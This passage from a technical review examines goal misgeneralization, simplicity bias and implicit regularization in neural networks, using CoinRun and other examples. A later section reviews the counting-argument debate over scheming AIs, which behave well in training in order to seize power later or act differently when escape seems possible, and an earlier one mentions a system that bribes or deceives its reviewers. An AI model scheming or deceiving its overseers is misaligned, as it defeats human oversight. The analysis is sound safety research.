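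*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*) and *p*<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*).

On this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and its paths are on average more probable under the agent hypothesis.

They tested this in a small gridworld where any accessible square could be the goal. One policy walked reliably to the place where the goal had been in training. The negative log probability of its path (lower means more probable) was 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis. Another policy got stuck when its starting square changed. Its path scored 72 under the agent hypothesis and 69 under the device hypothesis, which gave it a 7% chance of being an agent. So the definition distinguished the policy that pursued the wrong goal from the one that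 had lost competence.

This method would be much harder to use on a large network. Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable. The result also depends on which candidate goals the researcher lists. A researcher studying the yellow-line mazes who listed only "yellow things" and "lines" would have missed "whatever shows up in the green grid", which explained many of the agents better.

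MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. They turn this into a number. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. For each level of success the mouse could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it, and then they keep whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual moves. Here the best one also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability that it gives to the mouse's moves is

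0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gets ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a measure like this can point to the wrong goal. They took agents that were optimal for reaching a goal region in a grid with a cliff, and widened the region from one square to as many as four. As the region grew, the agents' measured goal-directedness toward the true reward fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score stayed higher when the researchers instead searched for the reward that best explained the moves. The agents went to the nearest squares in the region,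 so they behaved as if only those squares were rewarded. An observer who took the best-fitting reward for the agents' goal would have named something narrower than the reward they were optimal for.

The measure also depends on which outcomes the observer records. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. More importantly for learned goals, the measure describes behaviour on a particular distribution. On CoinRun's training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would get identical scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening on the environment might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that only correlate with them, but they leave that to future work.

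*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a definition based on interventions. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. For example, a mouse that usually finds cheese on its right will start going left if the cheese moves and the mouse has a chance to learn about the change. The paper objects to definitions like Orseau's, which are based on how well a goal compresses what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as an agent trying to block it would, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

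By this test, a game-playing network with frozen weights generally isn't an agent, because it keeps the same policy when the effects of its actions change. The network together with its training process is an agent, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. This fits the observation that varying the coin's position in training produces agents that pursue coins. But the test also seems to imply that the coin is the goal of the whole system and that the frozen network has no goal. It therefore leaves out "go right", which we need to predict what the network will do after deployment.

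### Would a complete prediction make goals unnecessary?

Suppose a theory predicted a trained network's output for any input, on or off the training distribution. It is hard to see what knowing the network's goal would add. A frozen network is a fixed function from its observations to its actions, so the theory would already cover its behaviour in levels with displaced coins and slippery floors. We could simulate any situation and check whether the result was harmful.

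Armstrong and Mindermann's result strengthens this case. They show that an observer who knows the whole policy, and so can predict every action, still cannot determine the reward from it. Knowing the reward would therefore not improve the observer's predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann need the reward because they want to help people get what they want, which means separating preferences from mistakes. Someone who only wants to know whether a network will do something dangerous doesn't need to separate them.

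Such a theory is hard to use because there are too many possible inputs to check them all. A CoinRun agent receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 29,000 digits. The theory could compute the agent's behaviour on any of these images, but somebody has to decide which ones to ask for. In Shah and colleagues' story of the AI programmer, the dangerous situations are those in which the system can bribe or deceive its reviewers. A tester who suspects that the system is seeking clicks on the approve button has a reason to try those situations, whereas a tester with only a table of inputs and outputs might never try them.

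A goal is also usually shorter to describe than a policy. "Go to the coin" covers rows of any length, whereas a table of moves needs an entry for every combination of the agent's position and the coin's position. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that a reward is usually a much more succinct and robust description of a task than a policy, especially when the task requires planning.

But a short description is useful only if it correctly predicts behaviour in untested cases. "Seek yellow things" stopped fitting many of the maze agents once the line was green instead of red. In Keys and Chests, the description that fitted best barely counted as a goal. Some networks may behave in ways that no goal can summarise. For example, if an agent preferred *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, no ranking of the three would fit its choices. Brown and Young's finding that their maze agents' preferences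 were largely coherent is therefore encouraging, at least for small agents in mazes.

On balance, we can do without goals only if we have a complete prediction of a model's behaviour and know which parts of it to examine. Existing theories are far from providing such a prediction, so describing a model in terms of goals is useful in practice as a hypothesis about how it will behave on untested inputs.

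The hypothesis doesn't have to name a unique reward, which makes the ambiguity of rewards less of an obstacle. Skalse and colleagues point out that identifying a unique reward is often unnecessary if all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended application. For CoinRun, a theory would have to predict, before anyone moves the coin, that the agent's behaviour will match the rewards for going right rather than the rewards for getting the coin. It could ignore differences within each group that never change the agent's actions.

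### Equal in training, different inside

Two networks can make the same moves in training but compute them differently. In the row of squares, one network might store "step right" for each square. Another might detect the coin, predict where each step leads, and choose the step that brings it closer to the coin. Training scores only the moves, so it scores both networks equally. If someone moves the coin to square 1, the first network still steps right, while the second turns back towards the coin. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think that such differences in networks' internal algorithms and representations cause them to generalize differently. They expect many of these algorithms to behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb.

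Many internal differences between two versions of a network have no effect on behaviour. For example, reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output for any input. Internal differences affect behaviour when the two versions give different outputs on some input the network will receive. They can also matter if somebody later modifies the network, even if the two versions behaved identically until then.

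*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines goals in terms of a policy's internal computation. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models for estimating the current state, predicting the effects of actions, and predicting reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, and scores the outcomes with the reward model. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of some desirable outcome, that outcome counts as a goal.

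If PlaNet's reward model favours the wrong outcome and engineers improve PlaNet's predictions of what actions do, the agent will probably make fewer clumsy mistakes. But as Ngo and colleagues point out, it could also pursue the wrong outcome more competently. The network that only stores "step right" has no such predictions to improve. This definition captures that difference, which a purely behavioural one would miss.

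The definition is harder to apply to a single network that learns its policy directly, like the CoinRun agent, because no component is labelled as the reward model. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how far such policies plan towards goals. They cite some evidence that the ingredients of planning can appear, including a study in which networks trained only on reward in a simple car-racing game also learned to predict the results of their actions. They forecast that planning will become more common as systems improve.

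Examining a network's internals could identify its goal without a list of test environments, so MacDermott and colleagues think this approach may eventually have advantages over behavioural measures like their own. But a researcher also has to find the part of the network that controls behaviour. The CoinRun agent's critic valued the end wall, for example, and anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong moves.

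## Does a bias toward simple functions say which goal is learned?

"Go right" sounds simpler than "get the coin", so a natural guess is that the CoinRun agents learned to go right because networks are biased toward simple solutions. To turn this guess into a prediction, we need a measure of simplicity and a reason why training would favour solutions that are simple by that measure. The most developed attempt to supply both starts with untrained networks.

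### Networks with random weights

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the input-output function the network computes with them. Many settings can produce the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured how unevenly the settings are divided among functions.

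Their main example was a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single output of 0 or 1. The inputs have 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible combinations, so listing the network's output for each one in a fixed order gives a string of 128 zeros and ones that completely describes its function. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such strings, about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and the network can produce almost all of them. The researchers drew the weights at random, up to 10 billion times, and counted how often each string appeared.

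Some functions came up many times in the 10 billion draws, which would almost certainly have produced no repeats if all the functions were equally likely. The probability of the function ranked *r* by frequency was close to 1/(*r* ln 2<sup>128</sup>), so the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

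The common functions were all simple. The standard measure of a string's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print 128 zeros, but most random strings can't be printed by a program shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers approximated it with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for strings with repeated patterns.

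They explain the pattern with a bound that Dingle and colleagues derived in 2018 from algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest descriptions:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights compute the function *f*, *K*(*f*) is its approximate complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the function. Roughly, the bound holds because a frequent output can be described briefly by specifying the map and the output's place in the frequency ranking. If the map itself is simple, a function with no short description therefore can't be frequent. The argument limits the bias a map can have but doesn't prove that any given map is biased.

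### From random weights to trained networks

Training doesn't draw weights at random, so these counts matter only if gradient descent respects them. Suppose that we draw random networks and throw away every one that makes a mistake on the training set *S*. Among the survivors, the probability of a function *f* that fits the data is

*P*(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*),

where *P*(*S*) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. The division by *P*(*S*) is the same for every survivor. If one function was a thousand times as common as another before we looked at the data, and both fit, it is still a thousand times as common afterwards. In this picture the odds between two tied solutions come entirely from the random network.

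Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, checked whether trained networks follow these odds. They trained a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits in 10,000 MNIST images, and did this a million times, each from new random weights. They stopped each run when the network first made no training errors, and recorded how it labelled 100 further images, which could be labelled in about 10<sup>30</sup> ways. They also estimated how likely random weights were to produce the same labellings, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

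The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The agreement was similar for other architectures, datasets and variants of gradient descent, although settings such as batch size made small differences. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the inductive bias is already present before training.

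Mingard, Rees and colleagues later provided evidence that this bias causes good generalization. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), they deliberately weakened the bias by using a type of network whose functions become more complex when the random weights are more spread out. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases of the same seven-input functions. When the target function was simple, networks with the weaker bias made far more errors on the other 64 cases. Even in these networks, the simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions with complexity *K* grows like 2<sup>*K*</sup>. In the normal network, the probability of each function falls roughly like 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets a similar total share of the probability. In the weakened network,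 the probability falls more slowly, so complex functions get most of the total because there are so many more of them.

This is strong evidence about why networks generalize to more data of the same kind, but neither study tested them on data of a different kind. The 100 extra images came from the same collection as the training images, and the 2025 study also drew its test inputs from the training distribution. The researchers in the 2025 study suggest that training itself probably adds biases that matter for large models such as GPT-4.

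The method does not depend on this restriction. If some of the 100 test inputs were game screens with the coin in the middle, the same count would show what share of the random networks that fit the training data move right and what share go for the coin. That would be a prediction about goals, but it would still be unclear whether reinforcement learning, in which the agent's own moves determine which screens it sees, follows the counts as closely as training on labelled images does.

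### What ten bits are worth

Without such a count, one has to argue from description lengths. Suppose that a policy of going right takes 20 bits to describe and a policy of getting the coin takes 30, and set *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Under the bound, the first policy has a probability of at most 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million, and the second at most 2<sup>−30</sup>, about one in a billion. The ratio of these limits is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. It depends heavily on the slope *a*, falling to 32 for *a* = 0.5 and to 2 for *a* = 0.1.

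The bound gives only the maximum probability of each policy, so it doesn't show that training is about a thousand times as likely to produce the first one. "Go right" could have a probability of one in a hundred billion, well below the maximum for the coin policy, without violating the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that random draws typically produce functions with probabilities near their maximums, but someone comparing two goals has picked them in advance, not drawn them at random. A function can have a short description and still be rare. For example, "output 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1" is short, but changing any single input flips the answer, and networks tend to favour functions whose output changes little when the input does.

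The description lengths also depend on the language. Any program in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so the two languages' shortest descriptions of the same function differ in length by at most the length of the translator. That difference is negligible when we compare a description of a million bits with one of two million, but it matters when the gap is ten bits, because almost any real translator is longer than that. A language with a built-in word for "coin" and none for directions might give 30 bits to going right and 20 to getting the coin. The bound would still hold in this language, with a larger *b* to absorb the difference, but getting the coin would now have the higher ceiling.

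The theory also doesn't single out one description language for measuring simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that there is nothing fundamental about Lempel-Ziv complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for a function, also correlate with its probability, but they are sensitive to different regularities, and which measure best captures those of the real world is an open question. Singular learning theory's measure, the local learning coefficient, needs no description language because it depends on the shape of the loss around a solution.

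### A short goal can need a long policy

The counts concern functions from inputs to outputs, which for an agent means its policy, but people who say that "go right" is simple usually mean that the goal is simple.

"Win at chess" is a very short goal. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could find perfect moves by searching every possible continuation, if it had practically unlimited time. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so perfect play is simple by that measure. But a typical network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input. To play well, it has to store a great deal of knowledge about positions, which makes its policy long. A commenter on the AI risk essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes this as a choice between two priors. The Solomonoff prior weights programs by length alone, whereas a speed prior also penalises long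 running times, so a goal that is simple under the first can be heavily penalised under the second.

Policies with competing goals often share most of their computation. In the cheese maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" both require finding a path, and the policies differ mainly in how they identify the destination. Their descriptions may therefore be very long but differ in length by only a few bits, in which case the choice of description language can change which is shorter. The relevant bits concern the network's input, such as the colour grids that many of the yellow-line agents relied on.

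A network also may not store its goal separately from its skills. The same essay quotes Beren Millidge, who argues that a clean separation is inefficient because the system has to keep information that would matter for any possible goal. If the two are mixed together, a network with a shorter goal may not need fewer weights.

### Which cue does a network use?

Experiments on image classifiers avoid some of these difficulties by giving a network two cues that each predict the answer and testing which one it uses. The best-known example is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

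In this 2020 study, each picture had two halves. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify every picture. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, so swapping the vehicle did not change their answers. The same was true of larger networks, combinations of several networks, and networks trained on deliberately perturbed images.

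They repeated the test on artificial data where they could define a cue's simplicity exactly, by the number of straight-line pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. They scored the networks by AUC, which is 1 for perfect ranking of the two classes and 0.5 for guessing. The AUC fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simplest cue but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all the others. Adding more of the complex cues didn't change this.

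Later work has weakened the case this seems to make for a strong rule that the simplest sufficient cue wins outright. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the pictures of digits and vehicles and reports that an analysis of the networks' leading spectral components generically finds networks that do attend to the vehicle, the harder cue. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

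Other studies suggest that simplicity is not quite the right variable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (roughly, how easily a network can pick it up). The paper varied the two independently and found that networks can rely on a more available cue over a more predictive one. The size, colour and spatial frequency of an image's background all affected how likely a model was to rely on it.

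A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how little description length may have to do with this. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two inputs. The core input is β<sub>c</sub>*y*, which always reveals the label. The spurious input is β<sub>s</sub>*a*, where *a* matches the label with probability α. For a linear model trained by gradient descent, the bias favours the spurious input when

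β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>.

With α = 0.95 and β<sub>s</sub> = 1, the left side is 0.9. The spurious input has the advantage when β<sub>c</sub> is 0.8, even though it is wrong 5% of the time and the core input is never wrong. It loses the advantage when β<sub>c</sub> is 1. Both inputs are single numbers, so neither rule is simpler to describe, and only the size of the signal differs. If the two cues agree perfectly in training, as the coin and the right-hand wall did, α is 1 and the condition compares only their strengths.

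The optimizer also affects which cue a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that tends to learn several features at once, on digit images containing a misleading pixel. Gradient descent generalized better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright and gradient descent concentrated on it. The 2020 study by Mingard and colleagues found little difference between optimizers, but it compared variants of gradient descent on ordinary test images, where the intended cue and a misleading one would have given the same answer.

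### How much data does it take to switch?

The most successful quantitative prediction in this area treats simplicity as something to trade against accuracy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as if it were compressing its training labels. A candidate rule *p* costs *L*(*p*) bits to describe, plus an average of *D*(*p*) extra bits per example because its predictions are imperfect. With *N* examples, the total is

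*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*).

A simple, unreliable rule wins when *N* is small, and a complex, accurate one wins when *N* is large. The switch comes where the totals are equal, at

*N* = (*L*<sub>complex</sub> − *L*<sub>simple</sub>) / (*D*<sub>simple</sub> − *D*<sub>complex</sub>).

Suppose that the complex rule is never wrong, while the simple one fails on 2% of examples, the same share of levels that Langosco and colleagues changed in CoinRun. If the simple rule's confidence matches its accuracy, encoding the labels with it takes about 0.14 extra bits per example. A gap of 10 bits in description length would then close after about 71 examples, and a gap of 1,000 bits after about 7,100. Reinforcement learning isn't label compression, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a small share of distinguishing examples could determine which rule is favored in a large training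 set. If the simple rule is a perfect proxy, meaning it never fails in training, the gap never closes and the prediction depends entirely on *L*.

Marty and colleagues measure *L* on the learner itself, which avoids choosing an arbitrary language for it. To find *L* for a rule that uses one cue, they shuffle all the other cues so that those carry no information, train networks on larger and larger samples, and add up the excess error made before the networks converge. A rule counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. They acknowledge that the result depends on the learner, but here that is an advantage.

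They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. A strip of pixels at the edge held one of many random patterns, which were reliable but took a lot of memorizing. The networks relied on colour when data was scarce and switched to the digit's shape with more data. In the setup with the patterns, they relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the patterns as data grew, so more data made them less robust. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

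This is close to what a theory of learned goals would have to do, since it predicts which of several rules a network will follow when those rules give different answers. The main weakness is that the researchers supplied the list of cues and could isolate each one. Marty and colleagues say that real tasks involve partly predictive cues that interact and may not separate neatly.

Engineers can use the same bias to look for shortcuts. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that has resisted decades of work probably depends on a shortcut, and proposes training a small network first to detect one.

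### Counting schemers

The same issues arise, with higher stakes, in a dispute about scheming. A scheming AI would behave well in training because it wants to gain power later for some other purpose. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out a counting argument for taking scheming seriously. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training serves them all. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore earn high reward, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, which concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason why training would avoid it.

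Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning implies that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers for each, so almost every function that fits the 992 sums gets nearly all the others wrong. Networks generalize anyway, even though they can represent the bad functions. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit the training data perfectly but do no better than chance on new data, and the weights of these networks lie close to those that ordinary training finds.

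The parody works against arguments that count functions and treat them as equally likely. Such counts fail because, as the experiments with random weights show, far more weight settings produce a given simple function than a given complex one. The experiments also suggest a more careful count that weights each function by its simplicity, and several commenters on the essay defend a similar one. Suppose again that the slope is 1 and that functions' probabilities are near their ceilings. An unintended policy with a description 10 bits longer than the intended one is then about 1,000 times less likely. But 1,024 such policies together are as likely as the intended one, and a million are about 1,000 times as likely. So the number of alternatives still matters when each is weighted by its simplicity.

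In ordinary learning, each new labelled example rules out about half of the remaining complex functions that sort things into two classes, so few are left after a few thousand examples. But no amount of such data can rule out policies that differ only outside the training distribution, so networks' success at adding new pairs of numbers is weak evidence about them. Belrose and Pope cite work showing that training performance predicts test performance even when the test data look fairly different. The effect of displacing the coin in 2% of levels supports the same conclusion, since countless strange policies fit those levels as well as coin-seeking does. In that case, though, the data did distinguish the two obvious goals.

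Simplicity is also used to argue that training may produce schemers. If almost any goal could lead a model to scheme, training could give a schemer a very simple one, whereas a well-behaved model needs a specific and therefore more complex goal. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" either means "likely", which makes the argument circular, or refers to the real biases of neural networks, which they think make scheming less likely. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little as inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it sees a subtle sign that it could escape. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

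Carlsmith agrees that simplicity is ambiguous, and thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal. This argument relies on something like the speed prior, and it lowers his estimate too. But he doesn't accept that the parody settles the matter. He argues that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before seeing the evidence, and that learning that networks don't overfit tells us about scheming only if we know which property of a solution training favors. If that property is simplicity, we still need to know whether schemers have it. He also asks in what sense a schemer behaves differently in training and afterwards, given that it pursues the same goal throughout.

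Carlsmith's argument therefore assumes that we know little about the inductive bias, while Belrose and Pope's assumes that what we know from ordinary generalization carries over to goals. The experiments described above don't fully support either assumption. A May 2026 restatement, *counting arguments in ai safety*, keeps Carlsmith's condition that the larger set is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the smaller one. Carlsmith has said that direct evidence about which solutions gradient descent favours would quickly outweigh the counting argument, and that he would rather see people examine that evidence than argue over the principle.

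## What do implicit-regularization and kernel theories predict when two cues both fit?

The argument over schemers depended on which solutions gradient descent favours among those that fit the data. For simple models, we can work this out exactly with either implicit-regularization or kernel theory, and the calculation is the same when two cues fit the training data equally well.

### Two cues and the smallest weights

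Suppose a model scores objects by colour and shape, which always agree in training. The colour input is *a* when the colour is right and −*a* when it is wrong, and the shape input is likewise *b* or −*b*. In training, good objects have inputs (*a*, *b*) and a target score of 1, and bad objects have inputs (−*a*, −*b*) and a target score of −1. The model's score is a weighted sum of the two inputs, so any weights with *a* × *w*<sub>colour</sub> + *b* × *w*<sub>shape</sub> = 1 fit the training data perfectly.

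Let *a* be 2 and *b* be 1. The (colour, shape) weights (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.2) all fit the data. An object with the right colour and the wrong shape has inputs (2, −1) and distinguishes these weights, which give it scores of 1, −1 and 0.6 respectively.

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting with both weights at zero, ends at 0.4 and 0.2. Each step adds a multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the ratio 2 to 1, and only one pair in that ratio fits. Its sum of squares is 0.2, the smallest of any pair that fits, compared with 0.25 for colour alone and 1 for shape alone. With any number of inputs, gradient descent from zero converges to the fitting solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

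For any scales, the minimum-norm solution gives the test object a score of

(*a*² − *b*²) / (*a*² + *b*²).

A colour scale of 2 and a shape scale of 1 give a score of 0.6, so the prediction follows colour. Equal scales give 0, a tie. If shape has the larger scale, the score is negative and the prediction follows shape.

This is an exact prediction for an object that never appeared in training, but it depends entirely on *a* and *b*, the scales of the two cues, which the theory takes as given. We can calculate them for a linear model that reads raw pixels, where a cue that changes *n* pixels by δ each has a scale of δ√*n*. Suppose one cue tints all 4,096 pixels of a colour channel by 0.1 and another brightens 25 pixels of a different channel by 1. Their scales are 6.4 and 5, so the faint tint outweighs the 25 brightened pixels. But nobody has a formula for the scales of "get the coin" and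 "go right" in a deep network.

### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the score of a correctly classified example grows. The data are called linearly separable if some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, and only their direction affects how the model classifies an object.

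Soudry and colleagues worked out which direction that is. A classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. They prove that on separable data, with a small enough step size, the direction of the weights approaches the one with the widest margin:

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + ρ(*t*).

Here *t* is the number of steps and *ŵ* is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(*t*) stays bounded for almost all datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, compares the margin's role here to that of the minimum norm in regression.

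The result follows from the loss, which makes an example's pull on the weights shrink exponentially with its score. An example with a score of 6 pulls about 1/55 as hard as one with a score of 2. As the scores grow, only the examples nearest the boundary still matter, and the weights turn towards a combination of those.

In the two-cue problem, every training object lies at (*a*, *b*) or (−*a*, −*b*), so the widest-margin direction is the one that gave 0.6. The starting weights affect the outcome less than they do in regression. In both settings, any initial preference for shape that leaves the training scores unchanged survives training, but in classification it is part of ρ(*t*), and the log *t* term eventually outgrows it.

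This can take a long time. Suppose that the starting weights favour shape, giving the test object a score of −4. With a suitable step size, its score after *t* steps is about 0.6 log *t* − 4, which becomes positive after roughly 800 steps. If the score starts at −8, it takes about 600,000 steps, because doubling the initial preference squares the number of steps needed. If the scales are equal, the log *t* term contributes nothing and the starting weights determine the outcome, however long training lasts. Different random seeds would then produce agents with opposite preferences, as in the yellow-line mazes, though those agents were not linear classifiers.

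Different optimizers keep different measures of weight size small, so they can favor different solutions. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent, and discuss coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and keeps the sum of absolute weights small. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps the largest single weight small in linear classification. The table gives the resulting score of the test object, scaled so that good training objects score 1. In the last column, shape appears in three inputs instead of one.

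| Optimizer | What it keeps small | Colour of scale 2, one shape input of scale 1 | Colour of scale 2, three shape inputs of scale 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | Sum of squared weights | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Adam | Largest weight | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one shape input, all three optimizers favour colour. With three shape inputs, Adam switches to shape because it spreads the weight evenly and the shape inputs outnumber the colour input. So even in a linear model with known scales, predicting which cue wins requires knowing the optimizer and how the cues are spread over the inputs.

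### How far the margin result reaches

Soudry and colleagues extended their theorem to deep networks only in a restricted setting where a single layer is trained. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) describes the same bias in deep linear networks, which have many layers but compute only linear functions.

The main extension is to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Networks built from the common ReLU units without added constants have this property. *Position* (2026) reports that Lyu and Li proved the result in 2020 and saw the margin keep growing in networks trained on the MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) relaxes the homogeneity condition, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous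 Neural Networks* (2026) covers two newer optimizers.

These theorems have a weaker conclusion than the linear one. Maximizing the margin of a deep network is a non-convex problem, so it can have many separate peaks. The proofs show that training approaches a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that such points may not be unique, and that this characterization doesn't connect the optimizer's bias to the type of features the network learns. If one network that relies on colour and another that relies on shape both satisfy the conditions, the theorems allow either.

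Another problem is that the results describe the limit of very long training, and in the linear theory, convergence to that limit can be logarithmically slow. Reinforcement learning agents and language models stop training long before reaching it.

### Why the reliable cue can lose

Now suppose shape is still always right but colour is wrong in a few training examples. In the two-input model, the widest-margin classifier ignores colour completely, however strong colour is and however few exceptions there are. Any weight on colour would lower the score of the exceptions, so the classifier would need more weight on shape to compensate.

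Real classifiers often still use the unreliable cue. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) find two mechanisms that explain why this happens on tasks that look just as easy.

The first comes from geometry. The example above had a single shape input, but the shapes of real objects vary, and a classifier needs larger weights to separate more of them by the same margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth on MNIST and CIFAR10 and suspect, but didn't prove, that it happens because larger samples contain harder examples. A classifier that uses colour for the majority and fits only the few exceptions by shape can therefore need much smaller weights than one that fits all the data by shape.

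Let *r* be the norm of the shape weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the norm needed to fit the whole dataset. With a colour cue of scale 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the widest-margin classifier's weight on colour lies between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. If *r* is 0.01, this weight is at least 0.8. If *r* is 0.9, it is at most 0.11. When the weight is close to 1, reversing an object's colour lowers its score by about 2, enough to misclassify an object whose margin was 1.

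The other mechanism is slow training, which can make a model rely on colour even when the widest-margin classifier would ignore it. Early in training, every example contributes about equally to the gradient, so the majority increases the colour weight. By the time the exceptions, where colour is misleading, have larger gradients than the other examples, all the gradients are small. In the two-input model with scales of 1 and exponential loss, the colour weight settles at ½ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of examples in which colour is right, while the shape weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. If colour is right 98% of the time, its weight settles near 1.95. After a million units of training time, the shape weight is about 12.5, so the colour weight is still about 16% as large. This model classifies the exceptions correctly but would fail on an object whose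 misleading colour was several times stronger than any in training.

To check this mechanism in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the unreliable cue was right for exactly half the images. They copied the images in which it was right until those images outnumbered the rest 10 to 1. Copying adds no new points, so it doesn't affect the geometry, but networks trained on the copied version relied on the cue more.

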